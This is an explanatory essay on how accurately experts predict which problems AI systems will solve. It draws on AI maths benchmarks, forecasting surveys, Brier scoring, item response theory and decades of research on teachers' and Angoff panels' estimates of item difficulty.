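# How well experts predict which problems AI will solve

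## What does it mean to predict which problems an AI will solve?

People who build tests for AI systems, forecast AI progress or decide when a model has become dangerous often start by asking specialists how hard a problem is, then treat the answer as a guess about whether AI will solve it. If a mathematician calls a problem very hard, for example, they assume that current models will probably fail on it. Researchers can check specialists' judgments of how hard problems are for people against decades of exam results, but they have only a few recent comparisons for AI systems.

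Suppose a mathematician reads ten research problems and marks the ones that a particular model will solve. Something close to this happened in February 2026 with First Proof, a challenge in which eleven mathematicians posed ten problems from their own research and held back the solutions for nine days. Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician who was not on the team, said in Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from publicly available models. The organisers' trials of such models produced two. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, amateurs and professionals who linked several models added one more, while Google and OpenAI, using their own systems, at least partly solved eight.

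Litt's number was about right for the systems he had in mind but would have been much too low for AI in general. He gave it after the results were out, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast recorded beforehand. He also didn't name particular problems, so we can't tell whether he would have picked the right ones.

### Order, number and date

An expert can be good at predicting how many problems a model will solve but bad at predicting which ones, or the reverse. Being good at either doesn't guarantee being good at predicting when a model will solve them.

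In 2026 Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, went through 652 open problems and picked those that seemed to him the most difficult and interesting. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) turned his selection into a benchmark of 68 items, an item being a single question, problem or task in a test. His selection ranks the problems only coarsely, into two groups, and mixes interest with difficulty. When a judge rates every item, researchers usually compute the correlation between the ratings and the items' measured difficulty. The correlation is 1 when the two rise together in a straight line (or, for correlations computed on ranks, when the orders match), 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they run exactly opposite. This measure of ranking accuracy ignores any constant error, so a judge who rates every item 20 percentage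 points too hard gets the same correlation as one who is right on average.

Level accuracy concerns exactly that constant error, the distance between the solve rate an expert expects (the share of items solved) and the real one. The usual measure is the mean error, with or without the sign. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, from a research group that tracks trends in AI, compares the median answers in a survey with the scores that models went on to reach. Four of the benchmarks had percentage scores:

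- SWE-bench Verified (software repairs): 88% forecast, 80.9% actual
- Cybench (security tasks): 62% forecast, 82% actual
- OSWorld (computer use): 60% forecast, 72.6% actual
- FrontierMath (hard mathematics): 40% forecast, 40.7% actual

The forecasts missed by about 10 points on average. If overestimates and underestimates are allowed to offset each other, the forecasts were only 6.6 points too low on average, because the forecast for software was too high. The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect, but the survey respondents predicted only a total, not which problems models would get right.

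Dates are harder to score, since many of the events have not happened yet. A good date forecast spreads probability over years. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) is a question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, about seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In mid-2026, the median of 17 forecasters was December 2035, with a quarter of the probability before 2030 and a quarter after August 2045. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, solved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November 2026, as djbinder recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). The median was nine years late, but the forecasters had given a one-in-four chance to a solution before 2030. The question may stay open for a while, because it requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal.

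The date on which one problem is solved cannot show whether forecasters' probabilities are well calibrated. If they are, then over many questions about a quarter of the events should happen before the forecasters' lower-quartile dates. Scorers can also split a date forecast into yes-or-no questions, such as "Will AI solve this problem by the end of 2027?", and score the probabilities as they would any others.

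### Scoring probabilities

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the model should solve about 30% of the problems they give a 30% chance. Checking this takes many forecasts. A forecaster can be well calibrated by giving every problem the average solve rate, but those forecasts don't show which problems the model is more likely to solve.

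The Brier score penalises both faults. It is the mean of (p − o)² over all items, where p is the stated probability that the model will solve an item and o is 1 if the model solved it and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an automated forecasting system, also gives the usual baseline of 0.25, which is the score for answering 0.5 to everything.

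The Brier score is "strictly proper", which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance is q, a forecaster who states p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q. The second comes from the randomness of the event, which expertise cannot remove.

### Difficulty for whom?

The difficulty of a test item is always relative to a group of solvers. The simplest measure is the proportion correct, the share of the group that gets the item right. In *Subject Matter Experts' Assessment of Item Statistics*, Bejar used this measure for an American test of written English, estimating it from samples of close to 2,000 students. He expressed it on a scale based on the normal curve, where higher numbers mean harder items. He also used values that had been "equated" across test dates, meaning adjusted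 for differences in ability between the students who sat the test at different times, because an item can otherwise look harder merely because a weaker group took it. Examiners who set pass marks with the Angoff method handle the same issue by asking experts about one imagined solver, a barely qualified candidate.

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, places solvers and items on one scale. A common version is the logistic model:

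P(solve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

P(solve) is the chance that this solver gets this item right, and exp is the exponential function. The solver's ability and the item's difficulty are measured in the same units, and when they are equal, the chance is 50%. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance rises as ability passes difficulty. A solver one unit above an item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a = 1 and 88% of the time if a = 2. If a = 0, every solver has a 50% chance, so the item gives no information about solvers' ability.

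*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) fitted this model to the successes and failures of AI systems on several benchmarks, then linked the difficulty scale to human working time, the unit used to measure "time horizons" (the length of task an AI completes half the time). It also tried a simpler alternative, the plain success rate on each item, converted to a similar scale. Plain success rates can mislead when some models haven't attempted every item. Liu and colleagues had results for about half of the possible pairs of model and item, and an item that only strong models attempted will look easier than it is.

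If a is the same for all items, their order from most to least likely to be solved is the same for every solver. If a varies, the order can flip. Suppose one item has difficulty 1 and a = 2, and another has difficulty 0 and a = 0.5. A solver of ability 0 has a 12% chance of solving the first and a 50% chance of solving the second. A solver of ability 2 has an 88% chance on the first and a 73% chance on the second. An expert who correctly learned the order from weaker models would get it backwards for the stronger one.

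Measured difficulty is also less reliable for AI than for students. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that estimates from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than estimates from large human samples. Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench tasks that no model had solved, because the method cannot reliably estimate their difficulty. The same rule could exclude most of a list of open research problems. When an expert's ratings disagree with measured AI difficulty, some of the disagreement may be noise in the measurement.

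### Five problems, worked through

An expert gives five problems the chances below, and the AI solves the first four.

| Problem | Expert's chance | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | solved | 0.0900 |
| B | 0.50 | solved | 0.2500 |
| C | 0.30 | solved | 0.4900 |
| D | 0.20 | solved | 0.6400 |
| E | 0.05 | not solved | 0.0025 |

The expert ranked the problems perfectly, giving every solved problem a higher chance than the unsolved one. But the chances were much too low overall. They add up to 1.75 expected solutions, a solve rate of 35%, while the AI solved 4, or 80%. The squared errors sum to 1.4725, which gives a Brier score of 0.29. This is worse than the 0.25 that somebody who knew nothing would have scored by giving each of the five problems a chance of 0.5.

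The perfect ranking is weak evidence of forecasting skill. E was the only failure, so the results test only whether it belonged at the bottom, and a random ordering would put it there one time in five. They don't show that A was easier than D. The ordinary correlation between the chances and the results is 0.66 rather than 1 because yes-or-no results cannot follow graded chances exactly.

If the expert's five probabilities were right and the results were independent, the model would solve four or more of the problems about 3% of the time. But independence is doubtful, because the same model attempts all five. If the expert judged the spacing between the problems correctly but placed the model's ability 2.7 units too low, correcting that one number in the logistic formula with a = 1 changes the probabilities to 0.97, 0.94, 0.86, 0.79 and 0.44, which add up to 4.0. A single wrong belief about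 the model can therefore make all five probabilities wrong without changing their order.

### What "the AI solves it" leaves open

Whether a prediction about Bloom's 68 problems proves accurate depends heavily on its wording. In the official run, each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved 2 problems and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, many with larger budgets, which raised the total to 5. According to the running tally in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. These counts give solve rates of 3%, 7% and 25%, so an expert who predicted "about 7%" would be too high by the first, right by the second and far too low by the third.

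Changing only the model can change the share of problems solved from none to nearly all. In October 2026, First Proof gave the ten problems in its third batch to five systems, with a 24-hour limit. The systems correctly solved 9, 7, 4, 3 and 0 of them, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

Repeated attempts matter most for problems at the edge of what a model can do. GPT-6 Astra settled one Erdős problem in all six attempts and another in one of three. If the second problem's true chance of success is one in three per attempt, and attempts are independent, three attempts give a 70% chance of at least one success. But 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems produced no solutions. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run, and one of the five solutions was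 left out of the official score only because it had cost $405.

A prediction also needs to specify which tools and how much human help the AI can use. Three of the five systems in First Proof's third batch could search the web, while the Erdős benchmark cut models off from the network and gave them an offline library of papers. According to its *FrontierMath* page for another set of open problems, Epoch AI used to credit a problem to AI only if the system had worked entirely on its own. In September 2026 it added a "human + AI" label, after several cases in which people had steered the model throughout but would probably not have succeeded without it.

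Someone then has to check the answer. The Erdős benchmark accepts only proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. This removes doubt about correctness but makes the task harder, because a model may find an argument and fail to formalise it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page AI proof whose Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. First Proof uses human referees instead. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that in the third batch a wrong solution could score below zero and a blank scored zero. Systems therefore had reason to submit nothing when a solution was doubtful, and one of the five declined half the problems. When a developer checks its own solutions, the count can change within days. OpenAI's chief scientist first thought six of the company's ten First Proof solutions from February were likely to be correct. After feedback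 from experts, OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) put the number at five or more.

The list of problems also has to be fixed beforehand. OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October 2026, but it had tried its model on about 4,000, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). That is a success rate of 9%, or about 6% counting only full solutions, which made up 63% of the 372. A forecaster could have correctly predicted both that AI would solve hundreds of open problems and that it would fail on more than nine in ten of those it tried.

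### Which experts?

"Expert" can mean at least three sorts of people. Subject specialists, such as Bloom or Litt in mathematics, know what people have tried on a problem and where they got stuck. AI researchers know how quickly the solvers are improving and how much a larger budget helps. Trained forecasters may know neither the problems nor the solvers especially well, but they have practice estimating the probability of uncertain events. The best known are "superforecasters", who have a proven record of accurate prediction. In the logistic formula, a prediction about a particular problem depends on both its difficulty and the AI's ability. Subject specialists are probably better at judging the difficulty, while AI researchers are probably better at judging the ability.

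Some people know both a subject and AI well, but that does not settle which problems AI will solve. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has followed language models closely, yet in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) he did not claim to have a precise classification of the problems that suit them.

Studies use the word "expert" differently, which makes their results easy to misread. In research on exams, the experts are usually teachers or test writers. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they are specialists in AI, climate, nuclear war or pandemics, and they are compared with superforecasters. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions, few of which can have depended on how hard a particular problem was. The institute's later panel, described in *Introducing LEAP*, surveys AI experts, superforecasters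 and the public separately. Keeping the groups apart seems wise, because their forecasts differed in an earlier experiment on AI benchmarks, described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Between 2021 and 2023, the superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, while the superforecasters were still guessing too low.

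## How accurately do experts judge what people will find difficult?

Researchers have compared teachers' and test writers' estimates of difficulty with students' actual results since at least the 1940s. In most of these comparisons, the experts do better than chance, but rarely well enough to replace a trial of the questions on real students. The comparisons cover only human solvers, and the conditions are fairly favorable because the experts know the subject and have often taught similar people for years, which nobody has done with a newly released AI model.

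### The Angoff method

Much of the evidence comes from setting pass marks, where a misjudgment of difficulty can fail a competent candidate. William Angoff described the usual procedure in 1971. According to *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities*, examiners use it for the tests that many foreign doctors take to practise in the UK, and for the first step of the American medical licensing exam. A panel typically works like this:

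1. The judges, who know the subject, agree on what a borderline candidate is like, meaning someone who knows just enough to pass.
2. For each item, each judge estimates the share of borderline candidates who would answer it correctly.
3. In "modified" versions, the judges may then discuss their estimates or look at some real results, and change their minds.
4. The organisers add up each judge's estimates to get a mark, then average the marks over all the judges.

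Suppose a judge expects 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of borderline candidates to answer the four items of a test correctly. That judge's pass mark is 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.4 out of 4. If two other judges arrive at 2.2 and 2.9, the panel's pass mark is the average, 2.5.

Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, describe how a medical school in the United Arab Emirates set the pass mark for a 120-item exam. Ten faculty members had two hours of training, practised on five questions and saw the students' previous grades. Each then rated every item alone, with the correct answers provided. Their ratings averaged 69%. The school subtracted an allowance for measurement error from that average, and 52 of the 73 students passed.

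Angoff judges assess each item instead of naming one percentage for the whole exam because exams vary in difficulty from year to year, and a fixed pass mark is unfair to candidates who sit a harder one. When this year's items are harder, the panel should lower the pass mark to match, but it can do so only if the judges' estimates change with the real difficulty. Suppose a new 100-item test is 10 marks harder for borderline candidates than last year's, and the judges' estimates reflect only half of that difference. The pass mark then falls by 5 marks instead of 10, and some candidates who deserved to pass will fail.

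Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, tested this assumption by asking 26 sixth-grade teachers to estimate how their own pupils, 724 in all, would do on each item of a 50-item science test used across the school district. The teachers made separate estimates for all their pupils and for the borderline ones. Their estimates for all pupils were better, but neither set was very accurate. This is worrying for the Angoff method because these teachers knew their pupils, while most Angoff panels have to imagine the candidates. Impara and Plake argue that if judges cannot estimate how candidates will do on the items, the validity of the pass mark is in doubt.

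### Putting items in order

Bejar's attempt to teach experts to judge difficulty is probably still the most patient one. Educational Testing Service, which developed the written English test, first issued it as a report in 1981. His four judges were test developers there with between 3 and 20 years of experience. In the first three three-hour sessions, they worked through 90 items. For each item, they wrote down an estimate, discussed it, estimated again and then saw the real figure. The correlation between their combined ratings and the measured difficulty stayed below 0.5.

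Bejar then gave them four more sessions, each devoted to particular kinds of error, such as faulty agreement or sentence fragments. In the final trial, the judges rated 100 new items, this time with a table showing the average difficulty of each kind of error. They predicted difficulty somewhat better than the table alone, so they were noticing something in the sentences, beyond the kind of error, that affected difficulty. But the correlation between their ratings and measured difficulty remained well below 0.8, the level Bejar thought necessary before ratings could replace trials with students. He chose that figure because it is roughly the correlation between the difficulties measured for the same items on two occasions.

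Later studies have covered different subjects and asked for judgments in different ways, but the experts have mostly been no more accurate. In *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty*, Zotos, de Jong and colleagues (2025) asked three machine-learning professors to estimate the percentage of students who would answer each exam question correctly. In *Comparing Estimated and Real Item Difficulty Using Multi-Facet Rasch Analysis*, Sayın and Gören (2023) asked Turkish specialists in educational measurement to rate items on a five-point scale from very hard to very easy.

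| Study | Judges | Items | Test-takers | Correlation with measured difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bejar, training sessions | 4 test developers | 90 on written English | close to 2,000 per test form | below 0.50 |
| Kassab and colleagues | 10 medical faculty | 120 multiple-choice | 73 medical students | 0.44 |
| Zotos and colleagues, neural networks | 3 professors | 59 true/false | 245 students over three years | −0.01 to 0.21 |
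| Zotos and colleagues, machine learning | 3 professors | 53 true/false | 293 students over three years | 0.06 to 0.24 |
| Sayın and Gören | 12 measurement specialists | 12 on educational measurement | 1,165 trainee teachers | about 0.03 |

The last figure is calculated from the item values in Sayın and Gören's paper. They conclude, more favorably, that the experts estimated items of medium difficulty well. But the experts rated the first item as the easiest, though students found it about average, and gave a middling rating to the item that students found by far the easiest. With only 12 items, a correlation of 0.03 is compatible with a true value between roughly −0.55 and 0.6, so this study is weak evidence by itself.

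Some other results are more favourable. *Relations between observed item difficulty levels and Angoff minimum passing levels* (Goodwin, 1999) found a correlation of 0.55 between Angoff ratings and the results of real borderline candidates, and 0.51 for all candidates. Brandon's 2004 review of research on modified Angoff methods concluded that we can be reasonably confident that judges' estimates rank items similarly to their real difficulty. *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests* (Bramley, 2020) cites that review and takes 0.6 as representative of published Angoff studies, but also mentions a study with correlations from 0.39 to 0.49. *The impact of repeated item development training* (2024) reports a much lower correlation of 0.14 for medical faculty. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) gives weak agreement with measured difficulty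 as one reason test developers seldom use expert ratings at scale.

I wouldn't average these numbers, and 0.6 looks to me like a generous summary of them.

The size of a correlation also depends on how much the items differ in difficulty. If an examiner adds ten questions on times tables to a university algebra exam, every judge will see that they are easier, and the correlation will rise even though the judges are no more skilled. True/false questions tend to lower the correlation, because a student who guesses is right half the time, which narrows the differences in solve rates that judges have to detect. The professors' results therefore probably understate their skill.

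Bramley reports a colleague's argument that it is more useful to measure how much the judgments reduce the error in predicting real difficulty. With the best rescaling of the judges' estimates, the typical error is √(1 − r²) times the error from predicting the average solve rate for every item, where r is the correlation between the estimates and real difficulty. If solve rates typically lie 20 percentage points from their average, a correlation of 0.6 reduces the typical error to 16 points. The medical school's 0.44 would reduce it to 18 points, and Bejar's target of 0.8 would reduce it to 12.

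A handful of students can do as well. Suppose the solve rates average 60% and typically lie 20 points from that average. The true rates then have a variance of 0.2² = 0.04, and a single right-or-wrong answer adds random variation of about 0.20 on average. If n students try the items and their answers are independent, the correlation between their results and the true solve rates satisfies

r² = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.20/n)

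Results from three students correlate with real difficulty at about r = 0.61, the level of a typical published expert panel. With ten students, r is 0.82. This fits Bramley's remark that results from fewer than ten candidates can track real difficulty better than expert judgment.

### Getting the level right

The three professors' combined estimates came within about one percentage point of the true average solve rate on both exams, but their typical error on individual questions was 23 points for neural networks and 20 for machine learning. Zotos and colleagues also tried a dummy model that gave every question the average solve rate of other questions from the same course. Its typical errors were only 17 and 13 points. The comparison is rough because they tested the dummy on a fifth of the questions, and it favours the dummy, which had dozens of real results while the professors had seen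 one. Even so, a person who knew the usual solve rate and ignored the questions' content would probably have predicted more accurately than the professors.

Studies of Angoff panels find somewhat smaller errors. Goodwin's judges were off by 12 points on average when they predicted the results of all candidates. In *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* (2023), eight judges rated two 90-item tests taken by 358 students. The study used item response theory to calculate how a borderline student should do on each item, and the judges' estimates missed by 14 points on average. On the first test, the best judge missed by 12 points and the worst by 16, so picking the best judge would not have helped much. Brandon was also less confident in judges' estimates of how difficult items are than in their ranking of items by difficulty. He concluded that the estimates probably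 deviate from real difficulty too often, and too inconsistently for a simple correction.

Experts sometimes underestimate difficulty and sometimes overestimate it. Goodwin's judges mostly expected too many candidates to succeed. Sayın and Gören's experts expected trainee teachers to average 51 out of 100, but they averaged 46. Sayın and Gören also cite a review of ten studies, eight of which found that teachers underestimated how hard tasks were or expected too much of their students. *Relationships between Bloom's taxonomy, judges' estimation of item difficulty and psychometric properties* (2020) found the opposite on an exam for medical students. The panel sorted 119 items into easy, medium and difficult, and put 54% in the right group. Another 34% were easier than the panel expected, and only 11% were harder. The panel called 16 items difficult, but only one was, based on the students'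 results. Some of this gap may come from different cutoffs for "difficult".

Bramley notes that studies from 1953 and 2014 both suggest that judges overestimate the difficulty of easy items and underestimate that of hard ones, so their estimates bunch together in the middle. *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* describes a similar drift towards the average among novice judges. A panel that does this will overestimate the difficulty of an easy exam and underestimate that of a hard one. This could explain the errors on both the medical exam, where almost nothing proved difficult, and the Turkish test, where students averaged less than half marks. It can't explain everything, since the professors' individual estimates were far off even though they had no consistent bias.

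Judges also disagree with each other about the overall level of difficulty. At the medical school in the Emirates, the strictest judge's estimates averaged 81% and the most lenient judge's averaged 59%. A student who scored 70% would have passed under seven of the ten judges. All ten had received the same training and the same definition of a borderline student, but the definition may not have helped. It described somebody who knows enough for a borderline pass yet struggles to score above the cut-off, and the judges' task was to set that cut-off.

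It is unclear whether borderline candidates are harder to judge than candidates in general. Impara and Plake's teachers judged the borderline group less accurately, but Goodwin's judges did better on it, and she classed 61% of their estimates for that group as accurate. Researchers have to decide which real students count as borderline before they can check the estimates, and the two studies may have done this differently.

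### Judging pupils is a different skill

Research on "teacher judgment accuracy" reports much higher numbers than these. *Teachers' judgment accuracy* (Kaufmann, 2024) summarizes the earlier reviews. The first covered 55 judgment tasks from 16 studies and found an average correlation of 0.65 between teachers' judgments and pupils' test scores. A later one covered 75 studies and found 0.63. A re-analysis of the first review corrected for problems such as measurement error and raised its figure to as much as 0.80, but also found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished.

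These correlations measure how well teachers rank their pupils, not how well they rank questions by difficulty. A teacher who has marked a pupil's homework since September can predict the pupil's next score largely from the previous ones, but a new exam question has no previous scores. The same teacher could rank a class perfectly and have no idea which question most of the pupils will get wrong. The logistic formula of item response theory has separate parameters for a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty. So a high correlation for pupils is no reason to expect a high one for questions, just as we can know which of two AI models is stronger without knowing which problems either will solve.

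### Why knowing the subject can get in the way

Specialists have usually forgotten what it was like not to know their subject. Skills that once took effort have become automatic, so when they estimate how hard a problem is, they can easily leave out steps they no longer notice. Researchers call this the expert blind spot.

For *An Investigation of Teachers' Beliefs of Students' Algebra Development* (2000), Mitchell Nathan and Kenneth Koedinger asked 105 mathematics teachers to rank algebra problems by how hard students would find them. Some problems were bare equations, and others put the same arithmetic into a story, for example about a worker's hourly pay and tips. Teachers tended to expect the equations to be easier, but students who were learning algebra did better on the stories, which they could often solve without algebra by working backwards or trying out numbers. High-school teachers,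 who had the most mathematical training, made the least accurate predictions, and middle-school teachers made the most accurate. Training may not be the whole explanation, because textbooks also tend to introduce equations before story problems, and teachers may have taken that order as a sign of difficulty.

In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Pamela Hinds had experts, people with intermediate experience and novices predict how long novices would take to complete a complex task. The experts predicted less accurately than the intermediate group because they underestimated the time more. Experts might differ from other people in more than experience, so in a second experiment Hinds varied how much practice participants got. Those with more practice again made worse predictions.

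Some evidence from physics, however, suggests that expertise helps people judge difficulty. In 2015, physics education researchers judged the difficulty of problems from an introductory mechanics course and were fairly accurate, although their knowledge of physics seemed to mislead them on some types of question. In a companion experiment, graduate teaching assistants and novices saw pairs of real exam problems and said which was harder. Those who knew more physics were right more often.

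These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate judging how hard a problem is from judging which problem is harder. Hinds's experts got the first kind of judgment wrong, whereas the teaching assistants only had to make the second. Sayın and Bulut (2024), in *The difference between estimated and perceived item difficulty*, describe an earlier Belgian comparison in which learners estimated the difficulty of items more accurately than experts did, but the gap disappeared when both groups ranked the items. So expertise may distort estimates of how many people will succeed more than it distorts judgments of which problem is harder. Nathan and Koedinger's result is an exception, since those teachers got the order wrong.

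Experts also rely on features that are easy to see. Sayın and Bulut used the answers of 20,000 students to measure the real difficulty of 40 items from the Turkish language section of the national high school entrance exam, and had 32 experts rate the difficulty of six of them. The experts' ratings depended partly on an item's length and readability, but neither affected its real difficulty. Sayın and Gören note that many studies of other tests have found longer items to be harder, while some have found them to be easier or found that length makes no difference. An expert who learned from one exam that longer items are harder may therefore wrongly assume the same about another.

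The factors a judge leaves out can matter as much. Sayın and Bulut also describe a study of a test for 35 students of Russian, in which the item writer correctly anticipated the effects of the language point being tested and the answer format, but did not consider how much the students would know about the topic of each conversation. Fluent speakers probably don't think of topic knowledge as part of the problem.

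An Angoff judge has to picture a borderline student and estimate how that student would do on a hundred questions. *The influence of performance data on awarders estimates in Angoff awarding meetings* notes that judges in some British vocational exams do this in two rounds. Judges can have very different borderline candidates in mind, and a specialist in one part of a broad subject may not know what a borderline candidate has learned in the rest of it. The three machine-learning professors were qualified to teach the courses but had never done so, and they had not seen how students did on the questions they rated. One declined to rate 22 questions, citing a lack of specific knowledge about some of the concepts.

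Even experts who judge difficulty fairly well may not be able to explain how they do it. Bejar asked his test developers to suggest why some items were harder than others and to test their explanations on later items. After 21 hours of training, they had no theory that worked. Without such a theory, an expert can't easily check a judgment or teach the skill to a colleague.

### What averaging can fix

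Examiners who defend the Angoff method can accept nearly all of this, because they need only the pass mark to be accurate. It is a sum of many estimates, so errors on single items can cancel. Suppose a panel's estimates have a typical error of 0.2 per item and the errors are independent. On a 100-item test, the typical error in the pass mark is 0.2 × √100 = 2 marks, which most examiners would accept. But if the panel also believes every item is 5 percentage points easier than it is, that adds 5 marks to the pass mark, and this error remains 5% of the total marks however long the test is. The same arithmetic applies to predicting how many problems on a list will be solved by adding up the chances of success on each.

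Using more judges also improves accuracy when their errors differ. Kassab and colleagues estimated that the reliability of the ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect, would rise from 0.53 with four judges to 0.85 with twenty. Although their strict and lenient judges were far apart, the average of ten such judges has a typical error of only about 2.3 points. *Insights into the Angoff method* (2016) argues from simulated exams that about fifteen judges give a reliable and valid pass mark for a test of 80 items or more. It recommends at least twenty judges for a test of fewer than 15 items, because errors cancel out less when there are fewer items.

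However, reliability only measures whether another panel of the same kind would give similar answers, and both panels might be wrong in the same way. The professors' estimates agreed moderately with one another, and more closely than they agreed with the students' results on the machine-learning exam. When Zotos and colleagues averaged the three professors' estimates, the correlation with actual difficulty was −0.02 on one exam and 0.17 on the other. The third professor's estimates alone had a higher correlation on both exams.

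Bejar's data show that adding judges can do little to improve a panel's accuracy, though he suggested that enough extra raters could in principle reach the correlation he wanted. His four judges' ratings in the final trial had a reliability of 0.91 to 0.95. Under the standard formula, even an unlimited number of similar judges would raise the panel's correlation with actual difficulty from r to only r/√reliability, a gain of 3 to 5%. The real limit may be higher, because his judges discussed each item before rating it and shared the same table of averages, which made them agree more than independent judges would. But adding more judges of the same kind would still not remove the errors they had in common.

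Bramley simulated how the accuracy of experts' difficulty estimates affects the pass marks they set. He used the real answers of 15,731 candidates to build two 60-mark tests. The pass mark on the first was known, and a simulated panel tried to find the equivalent mark on the second. With a moderate correlation of 0.6 between estimated and real difficulty, the panel came within one mark of the right answer about half the time and missed by three marks or more about a quarter of the time. With a correlation of 0.9, which he considered very optimistic, it came within one mark in 75 to 80% of trials.

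For comparison, he also set the pass mark from the results of 90 students per test, using a short test that both groups took to link the results. When each group of 90 came from only three schools, the typical error was slightly larger than the 0.6 panel's. When he drew the students at random from all schools, it was clearly smaller. A moderately accurate panel can therefore be about as good as a small and rather unrepresentative trial. However, he assumed in the simulation that the judges' estimates had the right average and spread, which favoured the judges, because in practice both are often wrong.

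Beck (2020), in *Ensuring content validity of psychological and educational tests*, reviewed 72 reports on how researchers had developed tests and argued that developers should not ask experts for facts they can reliably establish themselves. Developers can establish difficulty themselves when students can try the items first. Often students can't, because a trial could leak the questions of an important exam or cost too much. Bejar put the cost of a 50-item trial in 1981 at about $4,000, compared with $100 for each expert who rated the same items. Without a trial, a panel's estimates are better than nothing, provided examiners allow for a few marks of error in the result and don't rely on the estimate for any single item.

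## Are the problems that are hard for people also hard for AI?

Teachers and examiners judge how hard problems are for people. Anyone who uses their judgments to predict which problems AI will solve also has to assume that models struggle with the same ones. On questions with known answers, models usually do worse where people do worse, but there are many exceptions, and a strong model can solve most of the questions that a small group of people can't.

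### Two imperfect steps

Suppose experts' ratings correlate at 0.6 with human difficulty, the figure Bramley took as typical of Angoff studies, and human difficulty correlates at 0.5 with difficulty for a particular AI model. If the experts know nothing else about the model, their ratings will correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 with difficulty for that model.

To see why, put all three quantities on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

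rating = 0.6 × human difficulty + expert's error

AI difficulty = 0.5 × human difficulty + remainder

Some items are harder or easier for a model than their difficulty for people would suggest. If an expert knows nothing about the model beyond what human difficulty suggests, the errors in the expert's ratings are unrelated to these differences. The ratings and AI difficulty then have only human difficulty in common, so their correlation equals the correlation between the ratings and human difficulty multiplied by the correlation between human difficulty and AI difficulty.

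A correlation of 0.3 improves predictions only slightly. It reduces a typical error of 20 percentage points to about 19, while a correlation of 0.6 reduces it to 16.

The result depends heavily on what we assume the expert knows. With the other two correlations fixed at 0.6 and 0.5, the correlation between ratings and AI difficulty could in principle be anywhere from −0.39 to 0.99. It will be higher than 0.3 if the expert knows that a model reads diagrams badly and adjusts for it, and can be lower if the expert is wrong about the model's weaknesses.

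The 0.5 is plausible for some kinds of work. *HUME* (2025) compared people and models on language tasks and found a correlation of 0.52 between their scores across 19 combinations of task and language. For individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.57. But these are scores on whole tasks, which average out differences between single items, and with only 19 data points the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

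### Competition mathematics

The clearest agreement between what is hard for people and what is hard for AI comes from mathematics competitions. Epoch AI took problems from two American school competitions in 2025, the AIME and the harder USAMO, and from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It put them on one difficulty scale using ratings from Art of Problem Solving, a company that prepares students for competitions, and from Evan Chen, a coach of the American IMO team. Chen rates each USAMO and IMO problem individually, while the AIME ratings depend only on a problem's position in the exam.

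| Rating | Problems | Best results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | AIME, questions 1 to 13 | several models above 95% at each rating |
| 6 | 4 from the AIME | GPT-5 solved 69% |
| 7 | 5 from the USAMO and IMO | GPT-5 solved more than 67% |
| 8 | 4 from the USAMO and IMO | experimental or internal runs solved all four |
| 9 | 2 from the USAMO and IMO | no model solved either |

The ratings separated the problems well. They also show where models could solve problems, but not reliably. GPT-5 made four attempts at each of the four problems rated 6. It solved each problem at least once and succeeded in 11 of the 16 attempts (69%). On 15 similar problems from a student-run competition, it scored 78%.

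There is little evidence about problems at the top of the difficulty scale. The experimental models that reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 IMO solved five of its six problems and missed the only one rated 9. If the ratings had been assigned at random, the missed problem would still have had the highest rating one time in six. Those models had no published results on the other problem rated 9, so Epoch AI gave a public version of Google's Deep Think ten attempts at each of two problems from the 2024 IMO, one rated 8 and one rated 9. It solved neither, so the case for a barrier at 9 rested on three problems, and this model did no better on the 8 than on the 9.

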